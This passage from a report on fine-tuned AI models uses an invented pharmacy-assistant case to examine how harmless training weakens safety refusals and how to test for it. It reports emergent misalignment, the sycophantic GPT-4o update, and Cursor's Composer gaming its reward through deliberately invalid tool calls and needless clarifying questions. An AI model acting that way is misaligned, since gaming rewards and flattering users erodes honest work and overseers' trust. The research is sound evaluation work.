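A firm might easily miss this kind of damage. A second content filter flagged none of the rewritten examples, and one damaged model still refused ordinary instructions about as often as before (3.5% versus 3.0%).

Few companies would produce such data by accident, and the data had much less effect when it made up a small part of the training set. The pharmacy firm might come closer than most to producing it. Pharmacists have good reasons to ask about fatal doses and about mixing medicines with illegal drugs. A model built for the general public may not answer such questions readily, so the firm would be training it to do so.

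The problem also affects models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three of them. Training these models on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers picked the recordings for their effect, so that figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

### Image generators that improve as they become less safe

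A company that fine-tunes an image generator usually checks whether the pictures got better. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, showed why this check can mislead. They took 11 published methods for making Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, safer, for example by suppressing nudity or violence. They trained the versions these methods produced on harmless captioned photographs. Image quality improved in all 11, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before.

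Safety held up in some versions and not in others. The team's robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta h}},$$

where $\Delta h$ is the rise in harmful output after training. One method, RECE, scored 0.980, while another, FMN, scored 0.149 even though its image quality had improved greatly.

A model that doesn't change at all scores 0.5 under the formula, so only the four methods below that level lost safety in this test. Six lost safety after training on captions in other languages. FMN's score corresponds to a rise of less than two points on the paper's 100-point harmfulness scale. These numbers are better evidence of which methods last than of how much harm follows, although Alam and colleagues describe a more general collapse.

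Three annotators labelled 250 images to check the automated judge, which had wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones. Lighter training with LoRA add-ons preserved more safety for six of the 11 methods, but those runs were also much shorter, so the add-ons may not be the only reason.

### Emergent misalignment: narrow training on flawed data

The training data discussed so far was harmless, but training on narrow, flawed data can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave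 disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way, about half of its answers were misaligned.

The team ran three comparisons to find the cause. Models did not become misaligned in this way when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained simply to stop refusing carried out harmful requests but didn't become broadly malicious. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar results from the secure and educational code in the team's original preprint of February 2025. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, since a malicious assistant would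 slip a flaw into someone's code without telling them.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a modifier that tested only for refusals could miss the problem. The journal version also reports the effect in a model that had never had safety training, which means the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

The follow-up work most relevant to the pharmacy firm trained models on bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues report that this and similar sets of bad advice produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. A few wrong dosages among thousands of good answers would probably not be enough to cause this, since in one study they cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure. Most of this research used flawed data written by AI models. When one team used incorrect answers written by people, the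 models tended to become incoherent as well.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) looked for the same effect in Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles images and text. They trained it on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it unrelated questions. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, it scored 70.71 on questions about images and 41.19 on questions in text alone, so a text-only test would have understated the damage. Another AI model marked three answers to each question, and the scores use the worst of the three. The paper reports that 10% harmful data was enough for a score of 39.12. It gives the same score for a different experiment with a smaller LoRA add-on, so the 10% result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

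Inspecting the training data may not reveal the risk, especially if another model wrote the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

### What the tests can and cannot measure

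Most of these studies rely on one AI model to judge another, which can give badly wrong results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. When asked for something harmful, these models often replied with a single letter too, and the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many of those useless replies as unsafe. They also found that changing the judge or the set of questions could change the conclusion about whether training had weakened safety.

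Even when a test correctly judges that a model complied, it gives little information about how bad the answer is. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests separately. After training on Dolly, their Llama model complied with more unsafe requests overall, but the average toxicity of its answers to the hate-speech requests changed less. The Mistral model's answers became more toxic. None of these tests measures whether anyone would act on an answer or come to harm. In the pharmacy case, instructions for getting around a purchase limit would count as compliance whether or not they worked, and a refusal test wouldn't detect a wrong dose given to a pharmacist.

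Most of the experiments on harmless data also used models far smaller than the invented assistant, which has 70 billion weights. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues found the effect in larger models. After training on the riskiest examples, a 14-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers to 55% of harmful requests, and a 32-billion-weight model did so for 29%. Emergent misalignment has mostly been stronger in more capable models. A modifier therefore shouldn't assume that a large model is safe from these effects, or that its safety will decline by the amount measured in a small one.

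### Why harmless training can weaken safety

Researchers have three main explanations, and more than one may be right.

#### Safety training that mainly affects the first words

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each in light of those before it. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

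If an answer opens with "I can't help with that", the rest will normally be a refusal, so a model can pass most safety tests even if safety training changed little except how its answers open. Harmless fine-tuning data consists mostly of answers that start helping straight away. Training on it makes helpful openings more likely, perhaps for harmful requests as well. Once the model has started to answer a harmful request, such safety training does little to stop it from continuing.

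*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) developed this explanation using Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2 models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers. Staged training reduced these probabilities about three times as much in total as standard training, and the difference continued well past the opening of the answers. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that supply the first words of an answer. These results show that safety training can affect more of an answer than it usually does, but they are only indirect evidence about what happens in fine-tuning.

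#### Changes that overlap with what safety depends on

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and some changes affect safety much more than others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which altering a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while altering a random 3% had almost no effect.

Accidental damage is puzzling if safety depends on only a few of a model's directions. If a model has $n$ directions and safety depends on $d$ of them, a random change has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in those $d$ directions. With invented numbers, if safety depended on 1,000 directions out of a billion, that fraction would be one millionth.

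Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can start out clear of the sensitive directions and then curve into them. After a short training time $t$, the change in the weights is roughly

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg.$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the training objective, which sets the initial direction, and $H$ describes how that slope changes as the model moves. The first term may have no component along the sensitive directions even though the second does. In that case, movement along those directions grows with $t^2$, and the damage grows with the square of that movement, or $t^4$. Doubling the length of a short training run would then do about 16 times as much damage.

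This result depends on several conditions, including enough curvature towards the sensitive directions. The team could not measure the curvature because it required too much computation. Instead, they measured how much the final changes overlapped with the sensitive directions in two small models. After full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated risky datasets from safer ones, but it did not clearly do so with LoRA.

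Wang, Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that direction matters. When they moved a model's weights along their danger direction without any further training, its safety fell. They also tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on harmless Dolly data. At first the model drifted quickly along the danger direction, but its safety fell only slightly. Its safety collapsed later, as the drift slowed. The model seems to have had a margin of safety that the drift used up. The fast early drift fits poorly with the slow curve that Springer and colleagues describe, though the two teams defined their directions differently.

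#### Forgetting

A model that learns something new can lose part of what it learned before, including when to refuse. Fraser and colleagues tested this by keeping the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets but replacing the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these answers did much less damage than training on the originals. The fine-tuning process was the same in both cases, so the damage probably came from content or style in the original answers that was new to the model.

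This is consistent with forgetting, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. A model's own answers are already close to what it would generate, so learning them requires smaller changes to the weights, and they presumably begin the way its answers usually do.

### Recipes that preserve more safety

The simplest precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. That was still well above the 5.5% measured before training, and adding 1,000 examples worked slightly less well.

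A modifier can also drop the examples with the highest risk scores, although in the pharmacy case these might include the difficult questions the assistant most needs to learn to answer. Training on the model's own answers changes the model little, which limits both the harm to safety and how much the model learns.

Other methods restrict how the weights can change. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its developer's instruction and safety training, and uses the difference to correct a fine-tuned add-on. It needs no extra data or training. Springer and colleagues warn that corrections based on a fixed set of directions may fail as training continues, because the sensitive directions shift.

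*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting how often a model becomes less safe, rather than its average loss of safety. The result still depends on where the modifier sets the limit. In the invented hosted test, the model met a 5% limit but failed every request about purchase limits.

More methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning keep appearing. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) proposes one and cites at least nine others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that it is hard to say which works best, because even two highly cited methods, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA, were tested with different training settings, harmful questions and judges. Gulati and Raval found that further training on harmless examples substantially reduced emergent misalignment but did not eliminate it.

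### What a modifier could have foreseen

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues published "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" They described a hypothetical company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's safety too much, and faces legal liability when the new version produces harmful content. Since then, any company that fine-tunes a model for sale could have learned that harmless data may weaken the model's refusals.

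Many developers probably don't know that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues thought that most well-intentioned developers were "likely unaware" of the problem, though this was their impression rather than a survey result. Developers who don't know about a published risk may still have been able to find out about it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a company selling advice on medicines than for a hobbyist.

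The specific effects are much harder to predict. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed can give noticeably different results, and some models become no less safe. Although the hypothetical pharmacy firm could not have predicted that its assistant would start explaining how to get around purchase limits, it could have known that some refusals might weaken. That was reason enough to compare the new version with the old one before release.

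Emergent misalignment became foreseeable later. Betley and colleagues say their first findings surprised even researchers in the field, so before February 2025 a modifier had little reason to expect that training a model on insecure code would make it behave maliciously in general. Since then, the risk has been public knowledge for anyone training on data with a consistent flaw.

The upstream developer has had the same warnings. It can expect some customers to weaken its model's refusals by training on harmless data, even if it can't tell which customers will. The software firm is right that its data contained nothing harmful, but the harmlessness of the data is poor evidence that the training didn't cause the change.

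## Comparing versions to find what a change did

The software firm in the pharmacy case could settle much of the argument about its training data by comparing the model before and after training. A modifier can make this comparison before release to decide whether a new version is fit to use, and an investigator can make it after a harm to find out which change made the harm more likely.

### Setting up a fair comparison

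The firm can only compare versions it has kept. It needs to save more than the weights, because a model's behaviour also depends on how people run it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore tests the weights and settings as one unit. For the pharmacy assistant, that unit would also include the drug database, any filters and the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model before each conversation). A firm that uses a hosted service should compare versions early, because it loses the old one when the provider retires the base model.

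The firm then chooses test requests and settings, and uses the same ones for both versions. One setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Turning it down makes results look steadier, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and can make the score depend more on which questions the tester picked. The machine running the model can also affect scores. Kaplan ran one unchanged model on several rented servers and got scores that differed by up to about 3 percentage points.

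### Testing with reasoning on and off

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators often shorten or switch off this reasoning to save time and money. Kaplan found that this setting can determine whether a test detects a change.

The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to 6,000 medical questions, and other copies on the same questions with subtly harmful answers replacing some or all of the correct ones. Each copy then answered 240 new medical questions, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

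| Harmful share of training answers | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 7% | 54% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the AI judge recognised only 77% of answers already known to be harmful.

Kaplan also asked the models whether they would accept more access or resources than a task needed. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers refused about as often as the copy trained on correct ones. With reasoning off, it refused 30 percentage points less often. In a separate run, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the change. One likely explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning.

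For a firm with harmless data, the copy trained on correct advice is the more relevant one. With reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original model's. With reasoning on, the drop was 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a test of 35 requests. Kaplan had not planned this comparison and tested only two small models, so the size of the effect may not hold for larger models. But if pharmacists will use the assistant with reasoning off to get quick answers at the counter, the firm has to test it that way.

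### Working out whether a rise is real

Suppose the firm sends 400 harmful requests about medicines to both versions. The base model carries out 6 and the fine-tuned model carries out 30, so the harmful-compliance rate rises from 1.5% to 7.5%, or by 6 percentage points. Another 400 requests would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error estimates how much such results vary by chance. If the firm treats the two tests as separate samples, it is

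$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.015 \times 0.985}{400} + \frac{0.075 \times 0.925}{400}} \approx 0.0145,$$

or 1.45 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, which here gives a rise of about 3 to 9 points. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation.

#### Pairing the answers

This calculation ignores the fact that both versions received the same requests. Paired analysis compares the two answers to each request. Suppose both versions carried out 5 of the requests, only the base model carried out 1, and only the fine-tuned model carried out 25. Both refused the other 369. The standard error now depends on the 26 requests where they differed:

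$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{400}\left[\frac{25+1}{400} - \left(\frac{25-1}{400}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.0124.$$

Pairing narrows the interval to between 3.6 and 8.4 points. Some requests are harder than others for both versions, and comparing answers to the same request removes much of that variation. The gain is small here because failures are rare. The firm also gets a list of the 25 requests that the old version refused and the new one carried out. If the list includes all the questions about purchase limits, the firm can start by investigating how the new version handles those limits.

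The firm also needs a separate test of usefulness, because a model that refuses everything would pass the safety test but be useless in a pharmacy. Pairing makes more difference in this test. Suppose the base model answers 700 of 1,000 ordinary pharmacy questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answers 730. Treated as separate samples, these results are consistent with anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 7. But if the fine-tuned model corrected 60 of the base model's mistakes and made 30 new ones, pairing the answers narrows the range to a gain of about 1 to 5 points. The firm should still read the 30 new mistakes, since one of them could be a dangerous dose.

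#### When the test finds no failures

If the repaired model carries out none of the 400 harmful requests, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$(1-p)^{400} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0075.$$

A model that fails 0.75% of the time would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts. If the assistant received 10,000 such requests a year, it would fail about 75 times at that rate.

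The calculation assumes 400 independent requests. If the firm had written 40 requests and reworded each ten times, and the rewordings of each request always succeeded or failed together, it would have only 40 independent results. The true rate could then be about 7%. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error three times too small on one reading test. Kaplan points out that the evaluation Betley and colleagues used for emergent misalignment has only eight questions, however many times a researcher asks them.

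#### Repeating the runs

A model may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time, so the firm should ask each question more than once and average the answers. In one of Miller's examples, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Asking more times can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

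The firm should also run the old version twice and compare the results. Kaplan calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. On the questions about extra resources, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 3 points. If the pharmacy firm's base model carried out 6 requests in one run and 20 in the next, a rise to 30 after the change would be much less convincing.

Kaplan puts the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time at 2.8 standard errors, which is about 3.5 points for the firm's paired test. Detecting a change half that size would take four times as many requests. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates how many test items a comparison needs and adjusts for checking many categories at once. Without that adjustment, a firm that tests 13 unrelated categories and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each has about a 49% chance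 of at least one false alarm.

Using only the overall score would avoid those false alarms but could miss a real problem. In Kaplan's trial run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour hardly changed, while one of the seven got worse by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions on that behaviour and measured a drop of 12 points. A firm could likewise use its first test to find categories that may have got worse, then check them with new requests.

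### Checking the judge by hand

Most firms will use another AI model to mark hundreds of answers. Kaplan argues that this model need not be perfect, or even as capable as the model it marks. If it makes the same mistakes on both versions, those mistakes cancel out in the comparison.

This argument is only partly convincing, because fine-tuning can change the style of a model's answers, and the judge may assess the new style less accurately. The single-letter replies that Llama Guard wrongly marked as unsafe are an example. Such errors affect only the new version, so they don't cancel out when the two versions are compared.

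Kaplan checked the judge on 60 answers by personally marking 20 and having an independent AI assistant mark all 60. When an answer took a clear position, the judge agreed with these reviewers 96% of the time. The pharmacy firm could read all 36 answers marked as compliance, plus a random sample of those marked as refusals, without knowing which version produced each. A pharmacist should take part, because an answer about medicines can sound helpful but be wrong.

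Hand-checking won't show whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Kaplan's questions looked like test questions to two AI judges, but the ones that looked most like tests did not show smaller changes. Adding real requests from the counter, with personal details removed, would make the firm's test harder for the model to recognise.

### Repairing a version that fails

If fine-tuning has made the model less safe, the firm can filter its data, add safety examples or constrain the weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, compared these approaches. Their own method removes examples, scoring each example $x$ by

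$$\text{score}(x) = g(x)\cdot\nabla S.$$

Here $\nabla S$ is the direction in which moving the weights makes the model safer, and training on $x$ moves them opposite to $g(x)$. A high score therefore means that training on the example would make the model less safe. The team measured safety by how much more likely the model was to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I" than with "Sure", since refusals often begin with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure". The risk scores of Wang and colleagues work similarly but require extra training runs first.

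In the main tests, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples of summarising dialogue and 100 examples that damage safety. In one test, the 100 examples contained openly harmful answers. In another, the 100 examples gave the model a new, obedient identity but contained nothing obviously harmful. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each resulting model failed to refuse.

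| Repair | After openly harmful examples | After new-identity examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| Removing examples that Llama Guard flags | 7% | 53% |
| Mixing in 100 safety examples (SafeInstr) | 93% | 8% |
| Constraining the weights (SafeLoRA) | 99% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

None of the repairs made the model noticeably worse at summarising. SafeLoRA might have done better with other settings, since the team used its defaults. Hu and colleagues say that GradShield keeps the failure rate below 6%, which slightly overstates their results, since the rate was 6% in one test and 7% in another. When 90% of the training data was harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds of filtering.

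If the fine-tuned model passes its safety test, GradShield adds almost no computation. If it fails, scoring the data takes about as long as one pass of training, which the paper describes as 25% extra on a four-pass job. That figure excludes retraining on the remaining data, which takes up to four more passes. A four-pass job that fails its first test therefore takes up to about nine passes in total, and each further round of filtering adds at most four more.

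GradShield works best when fairly few examples cause most of the damage. If the pharmacy firm has thousands of useful examples that each weaken the model's refusals slightly, mixing in safety examples might be a better first attempt, since it requires few resources and worked well against data that wasn't openly harmful. GradShield also needs a safe model to calculate its scores. When Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned from harmful data, the filter stopped working. A firm that retrains every week should therefore calculate the scores with the original model, in case last week's version has become less safe.

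After any repair, the firm has to test safety and usefulness again, and it should set aside some requests for this purpose. If the firm keeps adjusting the model until it passes tests on the same 400 requests, passing no longer shows much about how it handles other requests.

### Replaying an incident

Suppose nobody caught the problem before release, and someone was hurt after the assistant explained how to get around a purchase limit. An investigator would restore the version in use that day, with its system prompt, settings and the earlier conversation, and send the same request again. One replay would show very little, because even ten replays in a row would go well about one time in five if the assistant fails 15% of the time. The investigator needs to run enough replays to estimate a failure rate, then undo one change at a time and measure the rate again, a test engineers call an ablation.

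In this invented case, the software firm had recently fine-tuned the model, and the pharmacy chain had recently written a new system prompt to instruct the assistant to give direct answers.

| Version replayed | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Original model, old prompt | 1% |
| Fine-tuned model, old prompt | 2% |
| Original model, new prompt | 2% |
| Fine-tuned model, new prompt | 15% |

The chain can point out that undoing the fine-tuning lowers the rate from 15% to 2%, and the firm can point out that restoring the old prompt does the same. Measured this way, each change seems to account for 13 points of a 14-point rise. But making either change alone to the original version adds only 1 point. The other 12 points appear only when both changes are present.

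One way to divide the 14 points is to add the changes in every possible order and average the results. If the fine-tuning comes first, it adds 1 point and the prompt then adds 13. If the prompt comes first, it adds 1 and the fine-tuning adds 13. Each change therefore gets

$$\frac{1+13}{2} = 7 \text{ points}.$$

This average is called the Shapley value in game theory. The shares always add up to the whole rise, and two changes with the same effects get equal shares. But courts have their own tests of causation, and the Shapley value would make a poor legal rule. Suppose the new prompt has two lines that only have an effect together. Counting each line as a separate change gives the fine-tuning 5 points and each line 4.5, so the chain's share rises from 7 points to 9 even though the assistant is the same. The calculation also leaves out whether the firm warned the chain about weakened refusals,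 and whether the chain tested its prompt.

Replaying the incident shows that the fine-tuning contributed, but not which training examples caused the problem. To find out, the firm would have to retrain the model without the suspect examples. Kaplan recommends keeping the amount of training and the settings the same, so that only the content differs. The firm should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

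In 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic attributed the decline to three overlapping causes: a change to the default reasoning effort, a bug, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Each of the three affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, which the company's tests did not reproduce at first. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of ablations found a 3% drop in quality (InfoQ, 2026). Three changes can combine in eight ways and ten in 1,024, so investigators who face many changes have to choose which combinations to test.

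### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

Developers can investigate causes that nobody else can see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

The first strong clue came from sorting ChatGPT's answers by the personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference.

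OpenAI then examined the models' training by comparing answers to the same task that did and did not mention these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour the answers that mentioned them. To explain why goblins also appeared in other personalities, researchers counted mentions of them during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases, which suggested that the habit had spread. OpenAI had also reused some of its models' answers as training data, which probably reinforced the habit.

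OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to reduce mentions of goblins.

Several different checks led to the same reward, which is good evidence that it was the cause. Retraining the same model without that reward would have tested this more directly, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the case as an example of how training one trait can change others. A downstream modifier could have counted how often the model mentioned goblins, but could not have traced the mentions to the reward, because only OpenAI could examine it.

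### xAI's explanation of Grok's conduct

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a software update on the night of July 7 accidentally brought old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours.

xAI says it ran several ablations to find which instructions were responsible, and identified three. They told Grok to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to go along with hateful posts instead of refusing. The company removed the old code and published the new system prompt. If this account is right, a few sentences of instructions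 changed Grok's behaviour without any change to its weights.

There was at least one other possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. In a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the historian Angus Johnston calls xAI's explanations "easily falsified".

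xAI's explanation could be true and still incomplete. The old instructions may have caused the worst posts only in combination with the newer one, much as the fine-tuning and the prompt did in the pharmacy case. Testing this would take at least four sets of replays, with each set of instructions present and absent. xAI's statement gives no failure rates for any version, so people outside the company have to take its word for which lines mattered.

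## Approving and reversing updates in systems that keep learning

Tracing a failure is harder when the product has changed again before the investigation ends. The software firm in the invented pharmacy case retrains its assistant every week on corrections from pharmacists. Each time, it has to decide whether to release the new version, and be ready to restore the old one if something goes wrong. If a product retrains several times a day, its operator has only hours for this work. Nobody can read hundreds of answers that often, so the operator has to settle most of the approval in advance by setting rules for what may change and which tests a new version must pass.

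### Cursor's retraining loop

The coding tool Cursor is the clearest public example. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains Composer, its coding model, on customers' everyday use. Developers usually train such models in simulated programming environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person giving it instructions. Cursor therefore also learns from real users, in a repeating cycle:

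1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards, which are scores for what the model did.
3. It calculates how to change all the model's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
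5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting responses to that one.

Cursor's update cycle takes about five hours, so it could release more than 30 versions in a week. Releasing quickly also helps training, because feedback on an old version is less useful for improving a newer one, and relying on it makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Slowing down to test more carefully would therefore make the training somewhat worse.

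Cursor measured the benefit of retraining Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. The retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. All three figures measure how pleased users were or how quickly the model worked, so an edit with a hidden security flaw would count as a success if the user kept it.

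### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Models trained on rewards often learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor found two cases in live training.

Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

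The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour looked sensible. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Good programmers also ask questions, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Composer's rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

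A simplified reward with invented numbers explains both cases. Suppose a successful attempt scores 1, a failed attempt scores −1, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. The average score for trying is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

An action that always scores 0 has a higher expected score than attempting the task when the chance of success, $p$, is below one half. Composer could avoid a bad score on hard tasks by making broken tool calls or asking unnecessary questions.

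Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to detect, since real users notice when a tool stops being useful. That is a fair point about coding, but it applies less where users like the wrong answer. In the pharmacy case, a pharmacist who meets an unnecessary refusal will probably type in a correction, but one who gets an answer the assistant should have refused to give has no reason to complain. Training on those corrections would teach the assistant to refuse less, even if every correction were reasonable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same risk in a hypothetical coding assistant, whose users usually have legitimate reasons to object when it refuses.

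### How OpenAI approved a sycophantic update

Even with slower releases, a developer can approve an update and soon have to reverse it. In April 2025 OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

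The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the favourable results despite its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

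The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. Cursor's measures have a similar weakness. An operator needs at least one check that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased, such as a pharmacist reading a sample of answers without seeing users' ratings.

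OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An operator that updated its product every five hours could have released about two dozen more versions between that Thursday and the end of the rollback, and would have had to work out which one to restore.

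OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results are good. It had said little about this update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce small updates in future.

### Stored memory and changed weights

OpenAI trained, tested and released GPT-4o's update as a new version, in separate steps. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described this as normal practice for frontier models, whose weights don't change during conversations with users. It thought continual learning at scale was still some way off for these models. Later that year, Pacchiardi and colleagues still counted memory features, but not weight changes, as widely used.

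Public evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier labs' main chatbots remember things about their users but aren't continuously retrained on that information. This evidence is some months old, and outsiders can't easily check it because companies reveal little about how often they update their models. Even Composer is a borderline case of continuous retraining, since each version's weights stay fixed until the next release.

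Stored memories are also easier to correct than weights. An operator can delete a single harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single harmful lesson from a model's weights. Going back to an older checkpoint removes the lesson, but usually also everything else the model has learned since. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends keeping what a system learns as text that people can read, and limiting how far the system can change from the version its developer tested.

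Stored memory still needs testing. OpenAI found that saved user memories sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. If many copies of a system share one memory, a bad entry can affect all of them at once.

### Comparing every update with the original

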